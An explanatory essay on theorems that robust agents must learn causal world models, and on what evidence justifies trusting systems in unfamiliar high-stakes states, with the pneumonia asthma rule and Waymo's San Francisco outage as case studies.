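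Mathematics is a special case, though, partly because a program can check the answers. Suppose each of a system's attempts at a proof has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success. After 5,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The checker identifies the valid proof, and the failures use only computing time. A doctor with the same success rate could not try 5,000 treatments on one patient. A checker can also grade any number of practice attempts during training, so developers can extend the coverage of the training data on demand.

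Mathematics also has no hidden confounders. The definitions and axioms contain everything that bears on whether a theorem is true, and who proposes a step, or why, makes no difference. In the hospital whose records omit severity, reasoning about the records cannot recover the missing information, which has to come from outside them. The rules of mathematics are also known to hold in the new problem, whereas in Kang's work on video generators, nothing guaranteed that balls would follow the same law at untested speeds.

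Corr2Cause and CLadder resemble mathematics in this respect. Corr2Cause states that the system is closed and CLadder supplies the causal graph, so a program can calculate the answers. Success on them shows that a model can calculate with causal assumptions it is given, but not that it would notice a confounder missing from real records or act on the right graph if it had one. Some of the tool-using agents had difficulty with this last step.

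There is less evidence on messier questions. In *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, a survey of tests based on particular situations, Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) note that few of these tests use material such as clinical records or legal cases. In the studies they review, models did well at picking the likely cause in a few sentences, but much worse at judging how strongly each of several causes had contributed to an event in a long text. Earlier GPT models also tended to infer causes where there were none. One possible reason is a gap in what text covers, since writers often say that one event led to another but rarely mention that two events were unrelated.

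## Theorems that robust agents must have learned a causal model

Several theorems apply to agents of any design and training, whereas experiments test only the networks and situations that researchers choose. The best known, from *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), states that any agent that copes with a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

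### What observation leaves open

In the hospital that did not record severity, two worlds in which the drug had different effects would have produced identical records. Elias Bareinboim and co-authors proved in 2022 that this kind of ambiguity is normal. Their causal hierarchy theorem concerns Pearl's first two levels, seeing and doing. In almost every environment, complete answers to all questions about seeing still leave some questions about doing open, unless one adds assumptions. The exceptions require such exact coincidences that an environment with randomly drawn probabilities would have zero probability of being one.

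In a presentation of their work, Richens and Everitt describe a medical assistant trained on people who take painkillers when they feel ill. A new user takes them because a doctor prescribed them for recurring headaches. To add some made-up numbers, suppose that half the people in the training records have a disease, and that 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy take painkillers. Then 80% of painkiller users are sick. If the disease leads people to take painkillers, prescribing them to everyone leaves the share of sick people at 50%. If painkillers cause the disease, and nothing else links the two, prescribing them to everyone raises the share to 80%. The records are the same in both cases, but a doctor who treats anyone with a probability of disease above 60% should treat the new patients only if painkillers cause the disease.

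A doctor whose threshold for treatment is 40% should treat in both cases, and so doesn't need to know which way the arrow points. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can make good decisions without being able to answer every question about interventions. The causal hierarchy theorem concerns the ability to answer all of them, so it doesn't settle whether agents need causal models. Neural networks also have inductive biases that are not assumptions about a causal graph, and these might be enough for good decisions. The claim that robust agents need a causal model therefore requires its own proof.

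### The theorem of Richens and Everitt

The proof uses a causal influence diagram, which is a causal graph where one node is the agent's decision and another is its payoff. Arrows into the decision show what the agent can observe, and arrows into the payoff show what the payoff depends on. The symbol δ stands for the agent's regret, which here means how far its average payoff falls short of the best policy's.

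The changes in the environment are local interventions and mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that does not depend on any other variable, such as "set it to 0", "add 3" or "swap yes and no". A mixture applies one of several such rules at random, with fixed probabilities. These changes are well defined for any causal graph, whereas making Y depend on X would require that Y does not cause X. The agent knows which change has occurred. If it had to find out, its task would be harder and it would still need any knowledge it needs here.

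There are two main assumptions. The first is that the decision doesn't affect anything else that the payoff depends on. This holds for a diagnosis, which doesn't change the disease, but not for steering a car. The second is that no single policy is best under every distribution. If one were, an agent could be perfectly robust by always following it, without knowing anything.

Richens and Everitt prove three theorems:

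- Theorem 1: If the agent's policy is optimal under every mixture of local interventions, then its choices determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables upstream of the payoff, including those the agent never observes.
- Theorem 2: If the agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture, its choices determine an approximate model. For small δ, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ. Weak arrows may be missing from the graph, but it contains no false ones.
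- Theorem 3: Conversely, a causal model is enough to work out the best policy after any such change, and for any payoff that depends on the same variables. Small errors in the model lead to proportionally small regret.

The first two theorems hold for almost all environments. An exception is an environment where X affects only how widely Y varies and the payoff depends only on Y's average, so the agent can ignore X without reducing its payoff.

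### Reading a model from an agent's bets

A made-up example shows how choices can reveal probabilities. An agent bets each day on whether a ferry will sail (X = 1) or not (X = 0), and wins 1 if it is right. An experimenter cancels the ferry with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone. The agent knows q. The ferry then sails with probability (1 − q) × P(X = 1), and the agent should bet on it as long as this is above ½. If the agent switches its bet at q = 0.375, then

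P(X = 1) = 1 / (2 × 0.625) = 0.8

The experimenter can now repeat the test while also intervening on other variables. Suppose the ferry is more likely to sail with a full crew, and a bonus makes a full crew more likely.

| What the experimenter fixes | The bet switches at q = | Probability that the ferry sails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.375 | 0.80 |
| Full crew | 0.444 | 0.90 |
| Incomplete crew | 0.167 | 0.60 |
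| Bonus | 0.412 | 0.85 |
| No bonus | 0.333 | 0.75 |

The second and third rows show that the crew affects the ferry. The fourth row gives the effect of the bonus on the crew. If y is the probability of a full crew when there is a bonus, then 0.9y + 0.6(1 − y) = 0.85, so y is about 0.83. The same calculation without a bonus gives 0.5. If the bonus makes no difference to the agent's bets once the experimenter fixes the crew, the bonus must affect the ferry only through the crew. The experimenter can work all this out from the agent's bets on the ferry, without asking it about crews or bonuses.

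The general proof also starts at the payoff and works back through its causes. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that an agent controlling its payoff despite disturbances must account for what influences the payoff, then for what influences those things, and so on.

Estimates from an imperfect agent are less precise. If its regret can be as high as 0.05, it may switch its bet too early or too late, and the estimate of 0.8 could fall anywhere from 0.76 to 0.84 (0.8/1.05 to 0.8/0.95). The experimenter would still detect the effect of the crew, but could miss an influence that changed the probability only from 0.80 to 0.78.

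Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. They allowed regret of up to 30% of the difference in average payoff between the two decisions, measured before any change to the environment. The method still found the right causal graph in about 90% of the environments. Guessing would have been right in 50%, since the method only had to determine which of the two variables influenced the other. The agents' decisions came from a program rather than a trained network. The program calculated the best decision and chose at random wherever the regret limit allowed either one. The simulation therefore shows that the method tolerates errors, but not that trained systems make errors this small.

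### The causal problem hidden in transfer learning

Transfer learning tries to use data from some environments to do well in another. If a training method could guarantee low regret after every local change, one could reconstruct the causal model from the policies it produces. The method computes those policies from the training data, so the data and any assumptions built into the method must already have been enough to determine the causal model. Transfer learning therefore contains what Richens and Everitt call a "hidden causal discovery problem".

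In the painkiller example, no method can guarantee good treatment decisions after every change if it has only the original records and no further assumptions. The guarantee depends on the direction of the arrow, which no method can infer from the records alone. This applies to an enormous neural network as much as to a simple regression.

Unlabelled data from the new environment can supply the missing causal information without an experiment, provided we know what kind of change took place. Suppose we know that an outbreak has made the disease more common, and we see more people taking painkillers, although we have no diagnoses. If nothing else has changed, the disease must influence painkiller use.

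That condition matters because different changes can look the same. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) gives the example of a fair coin that begins to land heads 75% of the time. The change might turn half of the tails into heads, or it might turn all of the tails into heads and half of the original heads into tails. An agent might have a sensor that predicts how the coin would have landed without the change. When the sensor predicts heads, heads is more likely under the first change but less likely under the second. Even a perfect causal model of the original coin doesn't show which change has occurred, so the agent has to consider both possibilities and look for more evidence.

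### Agents whose actions change the world

The assumption that a decision doesn't affect the environment excludes most of what people usually call agents. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proved a version of the result without that assumption.

Ceriscioli and Mohan's workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, illustrates this with a system that controls a garden sprinkler. The system observes the month and is rewarded for wet grass and penalized for using water. The month affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler affect the grass. An observer who sees the system's best choices under every change can recover the unknown probabilities in the causal model, such as the chance of rain in each month. The method also extends to sequences of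 decisions in environments that the agent only partly observes.

The workshop proof needs strong assumptions, however. The agent's choices must be optimal, whereas Richens and Everitt allow some regret. Whoever reconstructs the model must also know beforehand which variables the decision directly affects, and with what probabilities, so in the example the sprinkler's effect on the grass is an input to the method. The proof doesn't show that the agent has learned this effect, which is a significant omission if the question is whether an agent understands the consequences of its own actions.

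### Agents with many goals in one environment

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) address that question for a different kind of agent. Its environment stays the same, but it can pursue many goals, each with up to n steps. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent's chance of reaching any such goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

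The proof again relies on choices between two bets. Imagine a robot in front of a stiff door. It must commit itself at the start to one of two goals: push the door 100 times and have it open at most k times, or push it 100 times and have it open more than k times. If a perfect robot chooses "more than k" for every k up to 69 and "at most k" from 70 on, the door must open on about 70% of pushes. In general, if P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, the error in the estimate is at most

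√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For P = ½, this gives the following limits on the error:

| Steps in the longest goals, n | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Therefore, if an agent achieves goals with a thousand steps even a tenth as often as the best possible agent, it must have accurate information about its environment.

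By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that a short-sighted agent can be optimal for every goal that concerns only the next moment while its choices reveal nothing about the size of any probability. To choose between two buttons, such an agent needs to know only which is more likely to work, so it makes the same choice whether they work 90% and 80% of the time or 9% and 8%. Success at one-step tasks in an unchanging environment is therefore poor evidence that an agent has a world model.

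In an environment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents on increasingly long records of random behaviour. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's premise. The models recovered from them still had low average error, which fell at about the rate the theorem predicts as the agents learned to reach longer goals. This is encouraging for attempts to extract models from imperfect agents, although the environment was tiny.

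The model in this theorem contains less causal information than the one in Richens and Everitt's. It predicts the effects of the agent's actions, but not necessarily how two things that change at the same moment affect each other. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp and a fan at once. An agent can plan perfectly without knowing whether the fan's circuit runs through the lamp. If someone might remove the lamp, however, the agent would need to know this. Coping with new environments therefore takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

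### Average performance and hidden states

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the requirement of good performance on every task with good average performance. The paper calls its results selection theorems, because they show which internal structure good performance on a set of tasks selects for. They also cover agents that act partly at random. The central formula concerns a bet on whether an event will happen. Let m be the distance between the event's probability and ½, and w the agent's probability of making the worse bet. The regret, as a fraction of the best possible chance of winning, is

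δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

An agent that makes the worse bet 10% of the time on an event with probability 0.8 has a regret of 0.075, while one that always makes the worse bet on an event with probability 0.51 has a regret of only 0.04. Low average regret therefore shows that an agent makes the right distinctions when outcomes are fairly predictable, but it is little evidence that the agent does so when outcomes are close to coin flips.

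Nayebi also considers agents that can't see everything. Two situations may look identical now but call for opposite bets because of what happened earlier. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish them must often be wrong in at least one, so low regret on such tasks requires memory. Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* shows that, in partly hidden environments that can be restarted, an agent that is optimal for a rich enough set of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations.

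None of these results reaches Pearl's third level, counterfactuals. Nayebi proves that even exact knowledge of what each action does leaves counterfactual questions open in general, as the perfect drug trial did. Nayebi also stresses that what the agent must know depends on its tasks, since no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test. The evaluation therefore needs coverage too. If no test places the coin away from the end of the level, a perfect score doesn't show that the agent knows the difference.

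### From the theorems to real systems

Richens and Everitt conclude that "there is no robust control without 'understanding'". This follows only for agents that have low regret across a large set of interventions, which is a very demanding premise. With ten yes-or-no variables and four local interventions on each (leave it alone, set it to yes, set it to no, or swap the two), there are 4¹⁰, or more than a million, combinations, not counting mixtures. The proof doesn't use all of them, but it requires changes to every variable upstream of the payoff, including hidden ones. Nobody has shown that any deployed system has low regret across such a set.

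A system that copes with fewer changes may still have learned part of the causal model, as Richens and Everitt expect, but their theorems don't show how much. The theorems also exclude some changes, such as new variables or a biased selection of cases. Even an agent that coped with every change the theorems require could be unprepared for something its environment had never contained.

The theorems also imply that an agent without an accurate causal model must have high regret after at least one of the changes. This supports the causal explanation, but we can't tell from the theorems which change will cause high regret, or whether that change will ever happen. The tabular models that used non-causal columns, for example, did well under the shifts that actually occurred.

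Richens and Everitt say that a robust policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that anyone who knows the payoff can calculate either one from the other. This doesn't mean that the agent stores a causal graph or reasons with it. In the ferry example, the probability 0.8 can be calculated from the payoff and a list of instructions such as "bet on the ferry if q is below 0.375", although the number appears nowhere in the list. For a small environment, a long enough list could meet the premise of the theorem.

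For a large environment such a list would be impossibly long, so a robust agent would need a compact way to calculate its choices. That calculation might well resemble a causal model, but the theorems don't prove that it does. Richens and colleagues likewise say their result shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. To show that an agent uses its world model, researchers have to look inside the agent, as they did when they edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board.

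### Interventional coverage

The causal knowledge could come from experiments, from assumptions that the designers build in, or from text that reports other people's experiments. The theorems leave the source open, but they imply that no training method can make an agent robust to all these changes without one. Richens and Everitt note that rewarding an agent for success in many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model, but that it can't do so if its training data don't identify the model.

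With enough interventional coverage, both explanations are therefore correct. Suppose ordinary training on the results of many interventions produces an agent with low regret under all the changes in the theorem. The data were enough without an added causal method, which supports the coverage explanation, but the agent's choices now contain a causal model, which supports the causal one. No further test of the agent's behaviour under these changes could decide between the two.

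Without such coverage, neither remedy guarantees success. In the painkiller example, a causal method can't tell from the records alone whether the painkillers cause the disease or the disease causes people to take them either. Someone has to add an assumption, such as that the disease begins before people take the painkillers. If that assumption is wrong, the method will give wrong answers with as much confidence as a model trained in the ordinary way.

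The explanations still differ between these extremes, where an agent has experienced some interventions but far from all. If each of ten yes-or-no variables has at most two direct causes, 40 probabilities are enough to describe the whole causal model. By Theorem 3, an agent that knows the graph and these probabilities can work out what to do after any of the million combinations of changes, nearly all of which are new to it. An agent that lacks this structure may need to experience many more of those combinations. The dispute is then about how much data an agent needs and how well it can combine what it has learned.

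*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) provides some evidence on this from simulations with several agents. When models had the same training data and access to the whole environment, the causal graph gave no direct advantage in new conditions, where models with and without it had the same error. The graph did help when models had access to only part of the environment or when the environment's layout changed.

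## What each explanation implies for trusting an agent in an unfamiliar, high-stakes state

The robustness theorems describe an agent that has low regret after every change in a very large set. Nobody can test all of those changes on a hospital's patients or a city's traffic, so whoever decides to deploy a system has to rely on less evidence. What counts as good evidence depends on why the system would fail.

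### The asthma rule

A dangerous model can look good on the ordinary evidence, as the pneumonia project that Nastl and Hardt mention shows. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models for deciding which patients to admit. On one dataset, the networks had a 0.86 chance of ranking a patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method.

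Another program in the project produced readable rules, including one that said a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma raises the risk, but the rule reflected the intensive care patients with asthma had received. The researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern and decided not to use them on patients.

More records of the same kind would have reinforced the error. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die under intensive care, compared with about 11% of all patients. A hundred asthma patients would give an estimate of 5%, plus or minus about four points. Ten thousand would narrow the margin to less than half a point and make it nearly certain that asthma patients die less often. Testing on held-back records would not reveal the problem, because those patients had received the same care.

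If nearly every asthma patient went to intensive care, the records contain almost no asthma patients treated at home, whose death rate is the one that matters. Recording the treatment would not have supplied that rate, but it would have warned that the data were missing. Hospitals that treated more asthma patients at home could have filled the gap, and so could a randomized trial, though Caruana and colleagues note that randomizing care is usually unethical.

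People who knew some medicine caught the error because they could read the rule. Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. The model adds up separate risk scores for each of 46 features and for a few pairs of features, and it was slightly more accurate than the less readable methods in the comparison. It had learned the asthma pattern too. It also gave lower risk scores to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably because they also received earlier and more aggressive care. Nobody had noticed these patterns in the 1990s, so a neural network corrected only for asthma might still have sent other high-risk patients home.

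Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, points out that the same predictions would suit an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care. They are wrong only as advice on whom to admit. Caruana adds that deleting the asthma, chest pain and heart disease columns would not solve the problem. One likely reason is that other columns, such as wheezing, carry some of the same information. It is safer to train with the asthma column and then edit its score by hand.

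The readable model also had a coverage gap. The records listed a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients, whose rate was either normal or not measured, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. If a hospital began to enter normal rates as numbers, a patient with a rate of 80 would be unlike anyone in the training data. Adding ordinary records from such patients to the training data would close the gap. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs would also catch the problem, but it would not flag a patient with asthma, because the training data already includes asthma patients.

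### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis are designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. Sometimes a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and waits for the reply. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the worker advises the car but doesn't take control of it.

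According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities regulator, the first traffic lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above normal and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. The 829 cars that drove in the affected area that day made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help, although some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

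The stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. One of these was the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

The failure fits a lack of coverage better than a lack of causal understanding, but the coverage was lacking in the whole system of cars, staff and procedures. Waymo says its confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages. There is no public evidence that the cars followed a misleading cue, and they recognized dark traffic lights and had a sensible rule for them. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the failure looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

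Such a system can fail suddenly, in a way that tests with a few dark traffic lights would never show. Suppose, for illustration, that the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. At 10 requests a minute, nobody waits long, but at 25, the backlog grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and a new request waits seven and a half minutes for an answer.

Causation also matters here, because the power cut was a common cause of all the requests. Anyone who planned staffing as if the cars' requests were independent would have expected such a surge to be extremely rare. Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out. Marking the region gives the cars the reason the lights are dark, so they need to send fewer requests. It adds a missing variable, much like recording severity in the hospital example.

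The repair was specific to power cuts. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its San Francisco service again in November 2026 after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

Fixes for a known problem don't always last. In May 2026 Waymo halted freeway rides because its cars had entered closed construction zones, then resumed them later in the year. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that three cars entered another closed zone on November 5, and that the next day a car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the state wants evidence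 that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban. It isn't clear from the public accounts whether the cars had too few examples of such closures or relied on the wrong cues to judge that a road was open, so the case doesn't favor either explanation.

### What a clean test record shows

If coverage is the problem, the natural evidence is a long record without failures. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives, for large n,

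p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure.

For rare disasters, n has to be very large. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence of safety, and expected the fleets of the time to need decades or centuries to drive enough miles. Waymo passed 100 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, so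 the distance is now feasible, but the bound has a more basic limit.

It applies only to the mix of situations in the test. Suppose a car completes a million test trips without a failure. The bound for a particular state, such as a citywide power cut, depends on how many of those trips took place in it:

| Share of test trips in the state | Trips in the state | Highest failure rate compatible with the record |
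|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 26% |
| None | 0 | 100% |

If a disaster then puts half of all trips into the state in the third row, the overall failure rate could be 13%, despite the million successful trips. The remedy is to test rare states on purpose. Three thousand successful trials in a simulated power cut would lower the upper bound on the failure rate in that state to 0.1%, provided the simulation behaves like the real city.

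The trials must also be independent. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, noted that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking one another and warned against treating each car as separate from the wider system. If a thousand trips in one storm all succeed or fail together, they provide about as much evidence as one trial.

The calculation also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same throughout. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, says that such assumptions are normally wrong but that the calculation is still useful, because a claim that fails even under ideal assumptions is clearly too optimistic. The post also suggests asking how much a driving record adds to the confidence that careful design had already justified, since no company starts from complete ignorance.

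No amount of testing on existing records would show whether the pneumonia model can be trusted to guide care, because those tests only check its forecasts under the old care, and the danger comes from changing that care.

### Whether a system can tell that it is out of its depth

No test covers every state, so a defender of the coverage explanation will also want the system to recognize unfamiliar inputs and abstain, either by handing the decision to a person or by falling back on a safe action. To do this, the system needs a score that estimates how reliable its output is, and a threshold below which it abstains.

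*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten ways to estimate a trained model's accuracy on new data without knowing the correct answers. The tests covered 1,444 models and 29 test sets, 27 of images and two of text. One simple method uses the model's confidence. If a model is right on 90% of familiar images, the method finds the confidence level that 90% of those images exceed. If only 70% of the new images exceed that level, it predicts 70% accuracy. Another method compares different models' answers and treats frequent disagreement as a sign of low accuracy.

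For each test set, Yu and colleagues compared the order in which a method ranked the models with the models' true order. They called a method effective if the rank correlation was above 0.7. The last two columns show the correlations for the two methods just described:

| Test set | What changes | Effective methods, of 10 | Confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial damage to the images | 9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
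| NICO++ | Background | 9 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| PACS | Style | 5 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Terra Incognita | Camera location | 0 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Waterbirds | Water birds shown on land | 1 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| CelebA | Blond men only | 0 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays of ill women only | 1 | 0.05 | −0.53 |

The methods did well when the images were damaged or had new backgrounds. Yu and colleagues suggest that NICO++ was easy because its shift mostly changes the mix of images rather than the relation between an image and its answer.

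In the last three rows, the training data contain a strong spurious correlation, and the models are tested on the group that this correlation hurts most. Most of the blond people in CelebA's training photographs are women, so models tend to label blond men "not blond" with high confidence. A confidence score therefore can't reveal the error, and neither can agreement between models if they have all learned the same shortcut. Some methods had strongly negative correlations in these rows (as low as −0.96), so they tended to rank the worst models as the best.

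Yu and colleagues checked whether small groups were themselves the problem by splitting PACS by object type, which creates groups without a strong spurious correlation. Five of the methods did about as well on these groups as on typical data. This supports their view that spurious correlations cause the failures, though the comparison uses a different dataset. Spurious correlations can't be the full explanation, because every method also fell short on Terra Incognita, where nobody had planted or selected for such a correlation.

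The benchmark is in one way easier than deployment. It tests predictions of which of several models will do better on a whole dataset, whereas a deployed agent has to assess whether its own judgment is reliable in the case at hand. The results also come from classifiers, so they provide little evidence about agents that can gather more information before they act.

Self-assessment is therefore most useful if coverage is the problem. It offers little protection against a misleading cue, because the cue makes the case look easy to the agent. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran past the coin in levels made of familiar parts.

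Abstaining also has to be safe. The robotaxis in San Francisco detected when they were uncertain and handed the decision to people, but those people could not keep up with the requests.

### Looking for a causal error

If the problem is a lack of causal understanding, trust has to rest on tests that change something and observe the effect. The easiest test is to change the model's input. In the pneumonia project, the researchers could have switched "asthma" from no to yes in each record and watched a neural network's predicted risk. A fall would have shown that the network treated asthma as lowering risk, even though nobody could interpret the network itself. Testing all 46 features and their 1,035 pairs this way is easy, but the number of larger combinations grows quickly. The test also shows only how the model responds, and recognizing that the response is wrong takes medical knowledge.

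Changing the patients' actual care gives stronger evidence. Doctors could randomly assign patients to home or hospital if they consider them suitable for either. But they would probably exclude patients with asthma, so the group in most danger would remain untested.

Researchers can also stress-test a training method before using it. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* adds a false clue to hospital data, a column that copies the outcome but is sometimes wrong. In one version, the column is wrong 10% of the time on average in the training hospitals and 90% in the test hospital. A method that ignores the column should do equally well in both. This is a fair test of the method against a reversal the researchers thought of, but it doesn't reveal which real clues a finished model depends on.

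Tools that show which parts of an image drive a decision are meant to fill that gap. Researchers have used them to find a network that recognized horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, tested several ways to find and remove such cues when data are scarce and the cue is almost always present, as is common in medicine. Correction methods that used explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than the others. But the automatic tool for sorting images by the cue the model had used struggled with complex features and very rare exceptions.

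The repair was also hard to check, because the validation data contained few images without the cue. If there are only five such images, each one changes the measured accuracy on them by 20 percentage points.

The most consistent correction method makes small changes to an image until the model's answer flips, then adds such images to the training data. Its success could support either explanation, because it removes a misleading cue by creating the examples that were missing.

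Since no test can cover every change, the causal explanation also requires a statement of which mechanisms may change and which must stay the same. One way to write this down is a selection diagram, a causal graph with extra marks on the variables whose mechanisms may differ between places. For the pneumonia model, the mark would go on treatment, because the model is meant to change who gets which treatment. The diagram would then show that the link between asthma and survival runs partly through treatment, and so might not hold after the change.

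Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, found only 18 papers on building clinical prediction models that carry over to new populations, and reported that developers rarely use such methods. They also describe a team that combined models from five healthcare databases, but this variety only partly helped. On a new database, the combined model was better at ranking patients by risk, but its probabilities were still badly off, which matters when a doctor admits everyone whose risk is above a fixed level.

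### Evidence for deployment and the cost of a wrong diagnosis

The two explanations lead to different requirements:

| | If coverage is the problem | If causal understanding is the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Test record | Enough independent trials in each dangerous state | Trials in which someone changes the suspected cause or the policy |
| Unfamiliar inputs | An alarm that catches kinds of situation withheld from training, and a handover that works when many alarms sound at once | Useful, but not enough, since a misleading case can look familiar |
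| Features behind the decisions | A helpful extra check | Proof that decisions follow the causes and ignore planted cues |
| Stated limits | A list of the states tested | A list of the mechanisms that must not change |
| Reason to withdraw the system | It meets states outside the list | A mechanism on the list changes |

An agent that met the premise of the robustness theorems would meet the requirements in both columns for the changes those theorems cover. In practice, the evidence is always partial, so a developer has to decide which column to work on first and may choose wrongly.

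Suppose the hospitals had treated the asthma error as a coverage problem. They would have collected more records, seen the test results hold up and deployed the model. If 5% of asthma patients die in intensive care and 15% would die at home, sending a thousand of them home would cause 100 extra deaths. Those patients' records would eventually correct the model, because they would show what happens to asthma patients treated at home, but only after the extra deaths had occurred.

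A developer can also make the opposite mistake of blaming non-causal features for a coverage problem, and may then throw away useful information. Nastl and Hardt's tabular models, for example, predicted worse when limited to strictly causal columns. In San Francisco, auditing the cars' causal reasoning would not have increased the number of remote staff.

Waiting for proof that a car understands causes can also do harm. Waymo claims that its cars have 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers over the same distance. If that is right, keeping the cars off the road in the meantime would lead to more injuries. But the figure is an average over ordinary driving, so it can't justify sending a car into a closed construction zone.

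These costs suggest first asking whether the system's decisions will change the process that produced its data. The admission model would have changed who received intensive care, so its developers needed causal evidence no matter how accurate the model's predictions were. A system that only forecasts, like the insurer's, can rely more on data coverage, as long as nobody else changes the process.

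The hardest case is a state that nobody can reproduce. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake. A company can test dark lights, blocked roads and a dead phone network one at a time, and some of them together. To predict from those tests how its cars would behave in an earthquake, it has to assume something about how the failures interact. For example, remote staff can't advise a car that has lost its connection. If the company can't defend that assumption, it can still limit what the cars do on their own, but it would have to show that they can move out of an ambulance's way without remote help.
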